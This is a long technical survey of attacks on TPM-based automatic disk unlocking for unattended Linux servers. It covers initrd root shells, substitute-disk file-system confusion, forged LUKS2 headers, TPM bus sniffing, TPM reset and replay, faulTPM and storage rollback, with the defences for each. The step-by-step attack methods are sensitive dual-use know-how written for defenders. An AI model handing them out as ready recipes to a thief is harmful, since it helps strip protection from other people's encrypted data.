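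In the second, GRUB opened an interactive prompt instead of stopping when a signature check failed. An attacker could use that prompt to start the device's own kernel with extra options and get a root shell, a command prompt with full administrator rights, according to VulnCheck's *IGEL OS 12 11 secure boot bypass via unsigned igel conf file*. The disk was unlocked and the PCR values were unchanged. IGEL's *ISN 2026-20*, published on 17 June 2026, directs customers to version 12.9.0 or 11.11.150 for the fix.

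Including the full command line in the measurements and the policy would have stopped both IGEL attacks. A unified kernel image does this more simply than GRUB. According to a news digest by the security firm zkSecurity, an overview of the thin-client attacks also recommends unified kernel images, with systemd-cryptenroll.

### A root shell in the approved initrd

Measuring the initrd doesn't help if an attacker can take control of it while it runs. In August 2023, Pulse Security's *Mashing Enter to bypass full disk encryption with TPM* described such a flaw in Ubuntu 20.04 machines that used Clevis and dracut, a tool for building initrds. The company found it while testing an appliance that a client was developing, which had to restart unattended in potentially hostile places.

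On these machines, systemd requests the disk's passphrase, and any of several programs may answer. Clevis answers with the passphrase it recovered through the TPM, but the screen also shows an ordinary prompt in case someone needs to unlock the disk by hand. For a short time at each boot, a person at the keyboard can therefore answer before Clevis does.

Pulse Security connected a small device that imitated a keyboard and pressed Enter repeatedly, which Linux registered as about 70 empty password guesses a second. These used up the permitted attempts, while the delays that systemd imposes after wrong guesses kept Clevis from unlocking the disk. After a minute or two, the unlock failed and systemd opened a root repair shell in the initrd.

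The tester then ran Clevis by hand. The machine had started only approved software, so the PCRs were correct and the TPM released the key, though it sometimes took a few tries. The tester could also occasionally reach the shell by pressing Enter quickly on a normal keyboard. In 2016, someone found a similar flaw in Debian, where holding down Enter opened a root shell.

Sealing the key to more registers would not have helped. Even a PCR 11 signature that covers only the initrd phase is valid in this shell. The TPM receives the same commands whether the start-up script sends them or an attacker types them.

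Pulse Security recommended two kernel options that disable the shell and make the machine restart if anything fails early in the boot. On a GRUB server, the policy should also cover PCR 8, because an attacker could otherwise remove these options from the configuration on the boot partition.

An operator can also remove the prompt. ManKier's copy of the *crypttab* manual, which covers the file that lists a machine's encrypted disks, describes a "headless" option that stops systemd from ever asking for a password or PIN. This option suits systemd's own TPM unlocking but probably would not work with Clevis, which answers the same request that produces the prompt. Staff also can't type a recovery key at the normal prompt, so they need another way to repair a locked server.

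The YellowKey attack on BitLocker, which a researcher published in May 2026, also used a repair environment. Eclypsium (2026) reported that someone with a stolen Windows 11 laptop and a USB stick could use Microsoft's recovery tools to open a command prompt with the drive already unlocked. BitLocker's extension of PCR 11 does not prevent this, because the attacker can read the files without the TPM releasing the key again. Microsoft's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), lists Windows Server 2025 among the affected systems. According to Action1's *CVE-2026-45585*, the advisory also confirms that machines requiring a PIN are not vulnerable to this attack. The researcher claimed to have another attack that defeats the PIN. Microsoft had patched YellowKey by 12 June, when Harper (2026) reported in *Nightmare-Eclipse Drops Another BitLocker Bypass After YellowKey Patch* that the same researcher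 had published a further bypass.

### A substitute disk

In January 2025, the blogger oddlama showed how to get the key without altering the boot software or interrupting the initrd. The attack, known as file-system confusion, worked on a Fedora machine using Clevis and a NixOS machine using systemd-cryptenroll. It takes 10 minutes with the machine after some preparation, according to inks' *Bypassing disk encryption on systems with automatic TPM2 unlock* (2025), which quotes the introduction to oddlama's article.

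The attack relies on the way the initrd finds the root disk. It looks for an identifier called a UUID, which anyone can read from the disk and copy to another one. Planas, an openSUSE developer, explains what follows:

1. The attacker prepares a second encrypted disk with the same UUID, a passphrase they know and an operating system they control.
2. They put it in place of the real root disk and start the server. The firmware, boot loader, kernel and initrd are all genuine, so the PCRs hold the approved values.
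3. The initrd gets the real secret from the TPM and tries it on the substitute disk. It doesn't fit, so the initrd asks for a passphrase.
4. The attacker types the one they chose. The initrd unlocks the substitute and starts the system on it.
5. A program on the substitute asks the TPM to unseal the real secret. The relevant PCRs have not changed since step 3, so the TPM returns it.

The attacker already has the sealed object, because it is in the real disk's header. With the secret, they can open the real disk and copy its contents, or install something on it and put the disk back. openSUSE's developers had found the same attack internally some months earlier.

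Requiring a PIN prevents step 5 but rules out unattended restarts. The other repairs either make the TPM refuse the request in step 5 or make the initrd reject the disk in step 4. Developers disagreed about which approach addressed the cause. Borzenkov (2025), in *DOSing the TPM to leak the rootfs encryption key*, blamed a policy that stays valid after the machine has booted, while Planas blamed the initrd for handing control to a disk it had not checked.

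Both explanations fit the attack as oddlama described it. Planas's covers more cases, because some versions of the attack give the attacker the data without a second request to the TPM.

### Closing access to the key

If a server's signed PCR 11 policy accepts only the initrd phase, systemd's "leave-initrd" marker already blocks step 5. The attack still works if the policy also accepts later phases, or if it omits PCR 11, as many Clevis policies do.

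Administrators can also block step 5 with PCR 15. They seal the disk secret to a PCR 15 value of zero and turn on systemd's tpm2-measure-pcr option, which makes the initrd extend PCR 15 with a value derived from the volume key as soon as it opens a disk. The initrd can get the secret while the register is still zero. Once it opens any measured disk, including a substitute, the register changes and the TPM no longer releases the secret. BitLocker uses PCR 11 for the same purpose.

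Both settings are necessary. According to ManKier, the measurement is off by default, and without it PCR 15 stays at zero while the substitute's software runs. In May 2026, errorteapot asked Fedora to consider turning the measurement on for everyone. A Fedora maintainer replied that systemd should make any such change, because doing it in one distribution could break behaviour that users expect. The maintainer also thought Fedora's default uses should not be vulnerable in practice, given what the attack requires. That may be true for Fedora's typical users, but it gives little assurance to an operator who has deliberately set up unattended unlocking.

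Requiring PCR 15 to be zero works for a server with one encrypted disk. If there are two, opening the first changes PCR 15, so the TPM will not release the secret for the second. An operator can avoid this by storing the keys for the other disks in files on the encrypted root disk, so that only the root disk depends on the TPM.

The rule also conflicts with systemd-pcrlock. If every boot makes PCR 15 non-zero, the running system can never satisfy the policy that guards pcrlock's recovery PIN, so someone has to type the PIN after each kernel update.

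In *DOSing the TPM to leak the rootfs encryption key*, Planas rejected sealing the PIN under a more lenient policy as a solution. If the lenient policy still matched after a substitute disk had started, the attacker could get the PIN, approve an altered initrd and use it to collect the disk key at the next boot. If the lenient policy also stopped matching, the server couldn't update itself. Unattended updates therefore conflict with closing access to the key. Signing the policy on a separate machine avoids this conflict because the server doesn't need to approve its own kernels.

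### Checking the disk before leaving the initrd

openSUSE wanted to keep unattended updates, so its developers chose to check the disk instead. The initrd measures each volume key into PCR 15, but the TPM policy ignores that register. Just before handing over control, a service compares PCR 15 with the expected value and stops the boot if they differ. An attacker cannot reproduce the value with a substitute disk, because calculating it requires the real volume key.

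The order in which the disks open also affects the value. If *r*, *h* and *s* are the measurements for the root, home and swap disks, opening them in that order gives

PCR 15 = H( H( H(0 || *r*) || *h* ) || *s* )

Three encrypted disks can open in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 different orders, each producing a different measured value. A storage server with eight encrypted disks would have 40,320 possible values. openSUSE therefore added a service that opens the disks in a fixed order, leaving one value to predict. Predicting it requires the administrator's password because the tool has to read the volume keys. The prediction changes only when the set of disks does, so ordinary kernel updates remain automatic.

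The weak point is that openSUSE's initrd reads the prediction from the unencrypted boot partition, along with a signature and the public key for checking it. Planas admits that the signature adds little protection because the public key is stored there too. Unless something else authenticates that key, an attacker could calculate PCR 15 for a substitute disk, sign the value with their own key and replace all three items, and the check would pass.

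The check also runs late. A reply in *Is tpm2-measure-pcr really an additional security?*, a thread on systemd's mailing list, pointed out that an attacker may be able to interrupt a dracut initrd before the check and unlock the disk by hand. That would be the same attack as Pulse Security's, and the fix is also the same, which is to make the machine restart on failure instead of opening a shell.

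Version 260 of systemd added the fixate-volume-key option, which performs the check earlier. The administrator records a hash of the expected volume key, and systemd refuses to attach a volume whose key has a different hash. This removes the period in which a substitute disk is open but unchecked. If the hash is inside an initrd that the TPM policy covers, the attacker can't change it without changing a PCR.

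This is harder to do when a vendor ships the same signed initrd to every customer, because each disk has its own volume key. The expected value has to come from outside the shared image, and the initrd needs a way to authenticate it. A 2026 forum question, *Potential LUKS encryption bypass through filesystem confusion*, raised a similar difficulty with IncusOS, a server system whose users can't modify the initrd.

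### Two encrypted disks in one initrd

A machine that unlocks several disks in the initrd is open to another version of the attack. Suppose it normally has one encrypted disk for the root file system and another for /var, where programs keep their data. The attacker supplies a substitute root disk and relabels the real root disk as /var. The initrd unlocks the real disk with the TPM and the substitute with the attacker's passphrase. When the substitute's software starts, it can read the files on the real disk, which is already unlocked. The "leave-initrd" marker doesn't prevent this because the attacker needs nothing more from the TPM by the time it takes effect.

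Yann Diorcet raised a case of this kind on the systemd list in March 2025. Poettering replied that the developers had never meant PCR 15 to control disk unlocking (quoted in Patatetom, 2025, *Is tpm2-measure-pcr really an additional security?*). He said unlocking a disk was supposed to fill the register, so that other secrets, such as encrypted credentials for services, could later be tied to that system. He recommended using the boot-phase markers to control the order of events, and said the design assumed a single encrypted file system.

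Poettering explained why measurement is off by default and why the zero rule works badly with several disks. But servers with separate system and data disks are common, and the initrd on many of them may open both. Later in the same thread, he announced a change to systemd intended to stop a volume from being used for the wrong purpose.

The next table compares the repairs, assuming that the administrator has applied each one to every disk the initrd opens and that the attacker can't replace the expected values.

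| Attack | PCR 11 policy for the initrd phase only | PCR 15 must be zero | openSUSE's check | Fixed volume-key hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software on a substitute root disk asks the TPM for the key | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Substitute root disk, with the real disk opened as /var | Works | Depends on which opens first | Stopped | Stopped |
| Root shell in the initrd before any disk is open | Works | Works | Works | Works |

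### Forged LUKS2 headers

A disk can be unsafe to use even if it opens with the right volume key. In October 2025, Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* disclosed a flaw in eight systems for running confidential virtual machines. The processor protects such a machine's memory from the host computer, and a remote user can check which software the machine is running before trusting it with secrets. The host still supplies the virtual disk, so these systems encrypted it with LUKS2.

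The LUKS2 header specifies the cipher for each key slot and for the data. It could specify a null cipher, which ignores the key and returns its input unchanged. An attacker who could write to the disk could create a header with the null cipher for both. Any passphrase would then open the key slot, so the attacker didn't need to know the real one. The virtual machine would treat the disk as encrypted while reading the attacker's files from it and writing its own secrets to it in plain text.

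The maintainers of cryptsetup, the standard LUKS software, responded that LUKS was not designed to protect integrity in this setting and that older disks needed null ciphers. Version 2.8.1 rejects a null cipher in a key slot if the password isn't empty, but it still allows one for the data. The attacker now needs a genuine header made with the machine's passphrase, and changes only the data cipher to null. The real passphrase still opens the key slot, and the machine again writes data unencrypted.

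A null cipher can't decrypt anything already stored, so it directly exposes only the data written after the change. Trail of Bits describes the consequence more broadly, as the loss of all confidential data on the disk. The company had no indication that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

An ordinary server with a separate disk for checkpoints could have the same problem. An attacker might edit that disk's header, put an empty unencrypted file system behind it and return the server. The PCRs would match and the disk would open. If nobody questioned the missing files, the server would save new checkpoints unencrypted, and the attacker could collect them later.

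The volume-key checks would probably miss this. If the attacker leaves the key slot untouched, the volume key and its hash stay the same. PCR 15 would also have the expected value, because systemd's measurement does not include the cipher.

Trail of Bits recommends copying the header into protected memory, checking the copy, and opening the disk with it. If the software checked the header on the disk and then read it again, the attacker could change it in between. The best check, where possible, is a MAC, a keyed hash that reveals any change to the header. Two of the affected projects, Flashbots and Fortanix, adopted a MAC. Five others instead inspect the individual fields and reject anything except the expected ciphers and settings, which also works with existing disks. The eighth, Confidential Containers, said the affected code was not yet in production use.

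A third option is to include the header's settings, except random values such as salts, in the TPM's measurements or in the evidence a machine sends to a key service. The service can then refuse to release a key to a machine with a forged header. None of these methods authenticates the stored data itself, because the usual LUKS2 cipher, AES-XTS, has no integrity check.

### Authenticate the disk, then close access to the key

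The initrd should authenticate the disk as well as rely on the measured boot chain, and it should block further access to the key before it runs anything from the disk. On a server with a TPM, the initrd should check a protected copy of the header, unseal the secret, confirm that the volume key is the expected one, and then extend a PCR that the policy covers. If a step fails, the server should restart or halt without offering a shell.

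The initrd also has to confirm that the extend worked. *DOSing the TPM to leak the rootfs encryption key* describes an attacker who blocks communication with the TPM just as the initrd sends its "leave-initrd" marker. Adrian Vovk pointed out that systemd continued to boot after such a failure, which would leave PCR 11 at the value that unseals the key. In the same source, Poettering (2025) offered a simple fix and described a fuller one, in which the initrd would ask the TPM for a signed quote of PCR 11 and check it against a key recorded earlier. Poettering had not yet implemented quotes. Until the initrd has confirmed the new PCR value, it should treat the key as still available and keep control of the machine.

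## Physical attacks on the TPM, 2004 to November 2026

An attacker who opens a server's case can attack the TPM directly. With a discrete TPM, they can record the key as it travels to the processor, or reset the chip and send it false measurements. A firmware TPM has no exposed wires to tap, but it stores its data on a separate flash chip and runs on a processor that an attacker can disrupt.

### Reading the key from the bus

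When a discrete TPM unseals a key, it sends the key to the processor over wires on the motherboard. The TPM 2.0 standard lets software encrypt this reply but does not require it. Without encryption, anyone who records the signals gets the key. The attacker lets the server start its approved software, so the PCRs match and the TPM releases the key as usual, no matter how many registers it is sealed to.

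*Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds* (Fabio, 2024) describes the best-known demonstration. Microsoft had said that this kind of attack required skill and lengthy access to the hardware. A researcher known as stacksmashing tested how long it would take and extracted the BitLocker key in 43 seconds, using less than $10 of equipment built around a hobbyist microcontroller board. The target was a ThinkPad X1 Carbon laptop about ten years old, whose motherboard had an unused connector position that exposed the bus. The 43 seconds cover only the key, so the attacker must also take the drive or spend time copying it.

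Linux systems had the same weakness. *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* (Wetzels, 2022), published by the testing company Bureau Veritas, compared BitLocker with five Linux-based systems, including systemd-cryptsetup and Clevis, using an Infineon discrete TPM. None of them encrypted the reply. The key was easy to find in the recorded traffic because each tool's reply has a recognisable format, and Wetzels released software that extracts the key. Only one of the five, safeboot, required a PIN by default.

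Wetzels also notes that the attack can be slower outside a laboratory, because the relevant chips may be under a fan or on the far side of the motherboard, and the attacker may have to put everything back before anyone notices. This time limit doesn't apply to a thief who has taken the whole server.

The attack also works on a server that the attacker returns. Wetzels suggests hiding a small recorder on the motherboard to capture the secret when a user next enters a PIN, then collecting the recorder later or having it transmit the secret by radio. On an unattended server, the recorder would capture the secret at the next restart, without a user entering a PIN. The PCRs would not reveal the recorder, because it changes none of the software that the boot measures.

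### Encrypted TPM sessions

Software can protect the reply by opening an encrypted session with the TPM. A message in *DOSing the TPM to leak the rootfs encryption key* outlines the usual method:

1. The software gets a public key from the TPM.
2. It generates a random number, called a salt, encrypts it with that public key and sends it to the TPM.
3. Both sides derive the same session key from the salt and other values they share.
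4. The TPM encrypts the unsealed secret with the session key and adds an HMAC, so that the software can detect any change.

Someone recording the bus sees the encrypted salt but can't decrypt it, so they can't calculate the session key. They can still see which commands the software sends.

systemd has used this protection since version 251. Its release notes, *Systemd 251 released* (2022), say that unlocking a disk through the TPM now uses parameter encryption, the standard's name for encrypting the sensitive part of a command or reply. That release came out on 21 May 2022, less than three weeks before Wetzels published, so Wetzels had probably tested an earlier version. Security Innovation's *stopping bus sniffing with tpm encryption* later stated that neither systemd-cryptenroll nor Clevis supported parameter encryption, which was wrong about systemd.

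Clevis seems to have remained exposed for longer. In July 2025, Planas wrote that reading the bus could still work against it, but qualified this with "AFAIK". An operator who uses Clevis with a discrete TPM should therefore assume that the secret crosses the bus unencrypted unless a test shows otherwise.

Encryption alone does not stop an attacker who inserts a device into the bus. When the software requests the TPM's public key, the device can send its own key, decrypt the salt that the software encrypts with it, and open a second session with the real TPM. It then relays messages between the two sessions and reads the secret.

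Roberts (2023) addressed this in *tpm2*, a change to systemd that records the TPM's storage root key in the LUKS2 header when an administrator enrols the disk. At later boots, systemd encrypts the salt to the recorded key, so a device with a different key can't read it. Roberts notes that systemd trusts whichever key is recorded first, so the machine has to be in a known good state at enrolment. Anyone with the disk can also edit the header, so an attacker could probably replace the recorded key with their own unless the initrd checks the header against a protected copy.

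If the disk has a PIN, systemd also uses the PIN to derive the session key. According to a code comment in AlmaLinux's *0521 tpm2 add tpm2 set auth.patch*, this prevents a device on the bus from posing as the TPM and seeing the unsealed value. Unattended servers can't use this protection.

In March 2025, Poettering wrote in *DOSing the TPM to leak the rootfs encryption key* that systemd checked the TPM's identity when releasing a disk key but not when sending measurements. A device on the bus could therefore still tamper with the measurements.

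### Resetting the TPM without resetting the server

Encrypting the bus does not protect against an attacker who communicates with the TPM directly. *tpm sniffing* points out that someone could remove the chip from the motherboard, send it the expected measurements and ask it to unseal the key. An attacker can also do this without removing the chip.

In July 2004, Bernhard Kauer and colleagues found that setting one bit in a control register of a version 1.1 TPM reset the chip while the computer kept running. Kauer wrote, in a passage quoted by Werling and colleagues, that anyone could reproduce any PCR value after such a reset.

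After an attacker boots their own operating system, the TPM's registers hold values that the attacker can't change to the approved ones without a reset. Resetting the TPM returns the registers to zero, so the attacker can then send it the hashes of the approved boot loader and kernel in the usual order and reproduce the approved values. Anyone with copies of those files can calculate the hashes.

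In 2025, Werling and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin showed that this still works with TPM 2.0. They tested a Lenovo ThinkPad T480 laptop, which has its TPM on the motherboard, and a workstation with an ASRock B850 motherboard and a plug-in TPM module. Both ran Windows 11 with BitLocker's default TPM-only unlock, bound to PCRs 7 and 11.

The researchers started Linux from a USB stick and copied the firmware's event log. They then reset the TPM while Linux kept running, by briefly grounding a reset line on the laptop and by interrupting the module's power on the workstation. The log already contained most of the measurements that BitLocker required, because the firmware had just made the same ones. It lacked the measurement of the certificate used to verify the Windows boot loader, because Microsoft signs Windows and Linux boot loaders under different certificates. The researchers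 downloaded the Windows certificate from Microsoft and calculated the missing measurement from it.

The researchers did not have to change PCR 11, because the reset had returned it to zero, the value in the policy. The TPM released the volume master key, which gave the researchers full read and write access to the drive. Each attack took less than 10 minutes of physical access, most of it spent on the hardware, and the jumper cables cost no more than $5.

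Werling and colleagues say they have also confirmed internally that the attack works on Linux disks encrypted with LUKS. The attacker has to reproduce the values of whichever PCRs the administrator chose, but the newer policies make this no harder in principle. Signed policies and systemd-pcrlock both accept a session because its PCR values are approved, and the replay produces approved values. A reset also erases the "leave-initrd" marker in PCR 11 and the volume-key measurement in PCR 15, which normally block a second request for the key.

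An encrypted session protects the traffic from third parties, but in this attack the attacker's own Linux system is at one end of the session. After the reset, that system can open a valid session and decrypt the reply just as the owner's software would. The key that systemd records in the LUKS2 header helps the server identify its TPM, but the TPM can identify the server's software only through the PCRs, whose values the attacker has just supplied.

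Several other defences help less than they might seem to:

- A firmware password may stop someone from booting a USB stick, but an attacker with the case open can often clear it from the motherboard. Some firmware flaws also let code run before the password prompt appears.
- Hiding the PCR values and event log from the operating system would make the measurements harder to find. It would also disrupt remote checks and troubleshooting, and an attacker could still work out the measurements in other ways.
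- Recent Linux kernels protect their own TPM commands with a key derived from a seed that changes at each TPM reset, so they may notice a reset. In this attack, however, the attacker chooses the kernel and can disable the feature.

Werling and colleagues also cite two methods that need no wiring. In 2018, Han and colleagues used flaws in power management to reset PCRs and forge their values. In 2024, Hacky Solutions reset discrete TPMs through software alone. On some motherboards, resetting the TPM may also reset the whole machine, which would prevent the wired attack. The only way to be sure about a particular server model is to test it.

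Werling and colleagues dispute the Trusted Computing Group's claim that passive attacks, such as reading the bus, usually take less effort than active ones, and their objection is reasonable in this case. Equipment for reading the bus costs from about $10 for a purpose-built microcontroller device to $1,499 for a professional analyser. The attacker must also connect it to every relevant signal line, whereas a reset requires finding only one reset or power line.

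The researchers conclude that new computers should have the TPM inside the main processor or chipset, where an attacker can't easily record its traffic or reset it separately. For existing machines with discrete TPMs, they recommend requiring a PIN or password.

### Extracting the secrets of a firmware TPM

Moving the TPM into the processor package makes its security depend on the component that runs it. On AMD systems, that component is the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor that starts before the main cores. It checks the signature on its own firmware, part of which acts as the TPM.

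*faulTPM*, a 2023 study by Jacob and colleagues, defeated the Secure Processor's signature check with a voltage fault, which is a brief, carefully timed drop in the supply voltage. The fault makes the processor accept a signing key that the attacker has placed in the flash chip. The attacker can then run their own code on the processor and extract a secret value unique to that processor.

The firmware TPM keeps its permanent storage on the same flash chip as the computer's firmware, encrypted and authenticated with keys derived from this secret value. An attacker who has the value can decrypt the storage, find the seed behind the TPM's storage keys and decrypt any sealed object without the TPM checking its policy. Neither PCR values nor a limit on PIN guesses prevents this.

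The researchers carried out the whole attack on a Lenovo IdeaPad laptop and on a desktop motherboard with two different processors, covering AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations. With practice, they needed two to three hours to attack a new machine. The equipment cost about $195, more than half of it for reusable test probes, and required no soldering.

An attacker needs to carry out the voltage attack only once per chip, because the chip's secret value never changes. Afterwards, the attacker can copy the flash chip's contents and decrypt any new TPM secrets in about 15 minutes. An attacker could therefore extract the value before a computer reaches its buyer, then return later to read the flash. Clearing the TPM or enrolling the disk again would not help, since the attacker could decrypt the new storage with the same value.

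AMD can't fix the flaw in existing processors with an update, because it is in the hardware and in permanent start-up code. Jacob and colleagues expected a fix in the next processor generation at the earliest. They noted that Intel had already added circuits to detect voltage faults in the corresponding part of its chips.

Once an attacker has extracted the sealed secret from the TPM, a PIN helps only if the encryption software uses it for more than the TPM's check. BitLocker also encrypts the volume master key with a key derived from the PIN, so the attacker still has to guess the PIN. Jacob and colleagues estimated that, without the TPM's limits on guessing, this would take half a second for a typical four-digit PIN and 2.1 years for a 20-character password. The version of systemd-cryptenroll that they examined used the PIN only for the TPM's check, so the sealed secret alone was enough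 to unlock the disk. They recommended making the PIN part of the passphrase for the LUKS key slot.

### Restoring a firmware TPM's old storage

An attacker may be able to exploit a firmware TPM's storage without decrypting it, by copying the encrypted contents of the flash chip, waiting until the TPM changes them, and then writing the old copy back. The old data still passes its authentication check because the TPM created it, so the TPM needs another way to detect that the data is out of date.

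Some computers use a flash chip with counters designed to move only forward. Whenever the TPM saves an important change, the processor increments a counter on the chip. At the next start, the processor compares the counter with the value recorded in the saved data. The chip signs each counter reading with an HMAC key so that a device on the wires can't forge it.

*Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, ACM CCS, November 2026) tested this protection on nine AMD and Intel machines. The researchers first copied each flash chip's contents, made the TPM record a failed attempt to use a secret, and wrote the copy back. Seven machines detected the old data and reset the TPM, which made its earlier secrets unusable. The other two, AMD desktops without the special flash, accepted the old data. The researchers then built a small device, based on a $5 microcontroller board, that sits between the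 processor and the flash chip.

| Systems tested | Flash with counters | Old copy simply written back | With the device on the flash bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD desktops: ASUS B450 (Zen 2) and MSI B850 (Zen 5) | No | Accepted | Not needed |
| AMD laptop: HP OmniBook 3 | Yes | Rejected | Accepted |
| AMD laptop: Lenovo IdeaPad 5 Pro | Yes | Rejected | Not attacked, but probably vulnerable |
| Intel laptop: Framework Laptop 13 | Yes | Rejected | Accepted |
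| Intel laptop: Lenovo ThinkPad T15 Gen 2 | Yes | Rejected | Not attacked, but probably vulnerable |
| Intel NUC, MSI B760M desktop and Acer Aspire 14 laptop | No | Rejected | No attack shown |

On the AMD laptop, the device blocked the command to increase the counter and replied that the command had succeeded. The processor did not read the counter back, so the old data still matched it. The attack works with any manufacturer's flash chip.

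Intel's processors do check the counter, so the attack on the Framework laptop relied on a flaw in its Winbond flash chip. A voltage fault made the chip reveal its HMAC key in about one second, and the device could then sign false counter values. A secure design would use a new key for each session, but Intel derived the key from the same input at every boot, so one successful fault was enough. The three Intel machines without such flash seem to use a timer-based counter inside the processor, which the researchers did not defeat.

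Restoring old storage also restores the TPM's count of wrong PIN guesses. According to Microsoft's documentation, Windows TPMs allow 32 wrong guesses and then one more every ten minutes. At that rate, trying all million six-digit BitLocker PINs takes

1,000,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 19 years

On the Framework laptop, the researchers restored the old storage at each restart, which gave them another 32 guesses. They averaged 34.1 guesses a minute, so the worst case becomes

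1,000,000 / 34.1 per minute ≈ 29,300 minutes ≈ 20 days

In their demonstration, the researchers started close to the correct PIN and found it after 236 guesses, in just under seven minutes. At the same speed, finding an eight-digit PIN would take up to about six years. The attack requires the researchers' device and removing the flash chip from the motherboard, so it suits a stolen machine better than a brief visit.

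None of the manufacturers had committed to fixing the main flaws by the time the paper appeared:

- **AMD** learned of the blocked-counter attack in February 2026 and acknowledged it, but had given no technical assessment. The researchers believe that a firmware update could make its processors check the counter. They told AMD about the two desktops in November.
- **Winbond** received a first report in January 2025 and one about the leaked key in April 2026. It said that its engineers were evaluating the problem and might revise the chip, but gave no date.
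- **Intel** first rejected the report about its repeated key input, then reopened it in September 2026. It classed the problem as a weakness rather than a vulnerability, because it matters only after a flash chip has leaked its key. The researchers accepted this.
- **Microsoft** rated the Windows sign-in attack as moderate and not urgent. It agreed to raise the recommended minimum sign-in PIN from four digits to six. A different team was handling the BitLocker report.

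### Discrete or firmware TPM for an unattended server

In 2023, Jacob and colleagues preferred a discrete TPM for disks protected by a PIN, because nobody had extracted the complete contents of one, so its limit on PIN guesses still held. For disks without a PIN, they preferred a firmware TPM because reading a discrete TPM's bus was easier than their own attack on firmware TPMs.

The later studies support that advice for servers. systemd's encrypted sessions have made bus reading harder, but an attacker can still reset a discrete TPM in minutes with a few dollars of cable. In *faulTPM*, extracting the firmware TPM's secrets from the AMD processors tested took hours and more specialised equipment. Resetting the PIN-guess counter doesn't help an attacker on a server that has no PIN. The firmware TPM is therefore generally the better option where an operator can choose, although a thief with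 plenty of time can still defeat it.

The evidence comes mainly from personal computers. *Not Discrete Enough* and *Hello Again* tested laptops and desktops, and server motherboards may connect a TPM or flash chip differently. Servers may still be vulnerable. The voltage fault behind *faulTPM* was already known to work on AMD's Epyc server processors, and Jacob and colleagues had to adapt it for personal computers.

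Buyers also can't easily tell which protection a machine uses. On some AMD systems, the Linux tool fwupd reports whether the flash counters are active. Werling and colleagues know of no similar report for Intel systems, where someone has to inspect the motherboard and record the flash traffic. On AMD, an attack is currently possible whether or not the counters are active, but if they are, the attacker needs a device on the bus as well as an old copy of the flash.

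### Bringing back a withdrawn policy

Restoring old TPM storage could also bring back a boot policy that an administrator has withdrawn. systemd-pcrlock stores its current policy in an NV index, and a firmware TPM keeps its NV indexes in that storage. *Hello Again* restored the storage but tested the count of PIN guesses, not disk policies, so this is an inference from the design.

An attacker might copy a server's flash chip while the index still allows kernel 1. If the administrator later learns of a flaw in kernel 1 and replaces the policy, the attacker can return, restore the old flash contents and put kernel 1 back on the boot partition. PolicyAuthorizeNV should then accept kernel 1 again, and the attacker can exploit the flaw once the disk is unlocked.

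Requiring a vendor's signature as well would not prevent this, because the signature on kernel 1 never expires. Restoring the storage could even undo a TPM clear by bringing back the old seed, letting the TPM again load objects sealed before the clear.

The attacker needs a copy of the TPM storage made on the same machine before the policy changed, because each processor encrypts that storage with its own keys. The attack is therefore more plausible against a server that someone can reach twice than against one stolen in a single visit. If a server has a firmware TPM with weak rollback protection, an operator who withdraws a kernel because of a serious flaw should not rely on the NV index alone.

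### Replacing the PIN with a network condition

The usual advice after each of these attacks is to add a PIN. A PIN stops the replay attack because the TPM then won't release the key for correct PCR values alone. But it also rules out unattended restarts, as Jacob and colleagues acknowledge. Storing the PIN on the server for automatic entry doesn't solve this because the PIN then needs protection too, a point Wetzels makes about unattended devices.

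An unattended server therefore needs a second unlocking condition that a thief can't take away with the machine, and the practical choice is one that depends on the network. This is also an inference, since the studies recommend PINs and did not test network unlocking. With a Clevis policy that requires both the TPM and a Tang server, a thief who reads the bus, replays the measurements or extracts the firmware TPM's secrets gets only one of the two shares needed to unlock the disk. The disk stays locked as long as the thief can't reach Tang.

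The condition gives much less protection against someone who attacks the server while it is still in the rack. They could boot their own Linux system, obtain the TPM's share through a reset and send Tang a recovery request over the server's normal network connection. Tang would respond because it doesn't check what the machine has booted.

Kauer warned that resetting the TPM breaks remote attestation as well as sealing. In remote attestation, a TPM signs a report of its PCRs for another computer. If an attacker reset a genuine discrete TPM and replayed the measurements of a trusted boot, the TPM would sign false PCR values, and the signature would be valid. A service that relies on attestation would therefore have to consider how the machine's TPM could be attacked.

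## 2016 to 2026: key brokers that check boot state before releasing a key

Unlike Tang, a key broker checks evidence of what a server booted before it releases a decryption key.

If a server's own TPM policy controls key release, the owner cannot change that policy once the server is stolen. A broker moves the decision off the server, so the owner can delete the stolen server's entry and its next key request will fail, without affecting the rest of a 2,000-server fleet. To withdraw a flawed kernel, the owner changes the broker's list once instead of updating every TPM, and the change also covers servers that were switched off at the time. The broker logs each request, so staff can compare key releases with planned restarts.

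A broker also needs fewer approved values because it can check each event log entry separately. The example fleet that needed 120 signed policies to cover every combination of firmware and kernel would need only 3 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 14 approved hashes, if each version of each component adds one log entry.

### Enrolling a server's TPM

Keylime, which began at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, is an early open-source system of this kind. Schear, Cable and colleagues designed it for customers who rent cloud machines and don't want to hand their secrets to the provider (*Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud*, 2016). According to *PRA-TLS* (2026), it still has four main parts: an agent on each server, a registrar that records TPM keys, a verifier that checks evidence, and a command-line tool called the tenant, which the operator uses.

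The verifier relies on quotes, which are statements of PCR values signed by a TPM. It therefore needs to know that the signing key is inside a real TPM and not in a program that imitates one. Two keys make this possible. The manufacturer certifies an endorsement key in each TPM, which can only decrypt, and the TPM creates an attestation key, which signs quotes. Enrolment links them:

1. The agent sends the registrar the server's ID and the public halves of both keys.
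2. The registrar checks that the endorsement key comes from a TPM manufacturer.
3. It picks a random key, encrypts it together with a hash of the attestation key, and uses the endorsement key to do so.
4. The TPM decrypts the message, but gives up the random key only if it also holds the attestation key that matches the hash.
5. The agent uses the random key to compute an HMAC of the server's ID. If the HMAC is correct, the registrar accepts the attestation key.

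This proves that the attestation key is in a genuine TPM, but not which computer the TPM is in. *Attestation Security*, in Keylime's current documentation, explains that the endorsement certificate contains no information about the machine, and that Keylime does not check the machine's identity by default. The agent could also report a false ID. An operator therefore has to compare each endorsement key with an inventory, or use the identity certificates that some manufacturers install in their servers.

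### One release, step by step

In the 2016 design, the operator creates a fresh key K for each server and uses it to encrypt whatever the server needs at start-up, such as its disk key. The operator then splits K into two shares by choosing a random number V of the same length and computing

U = K ⊕ V

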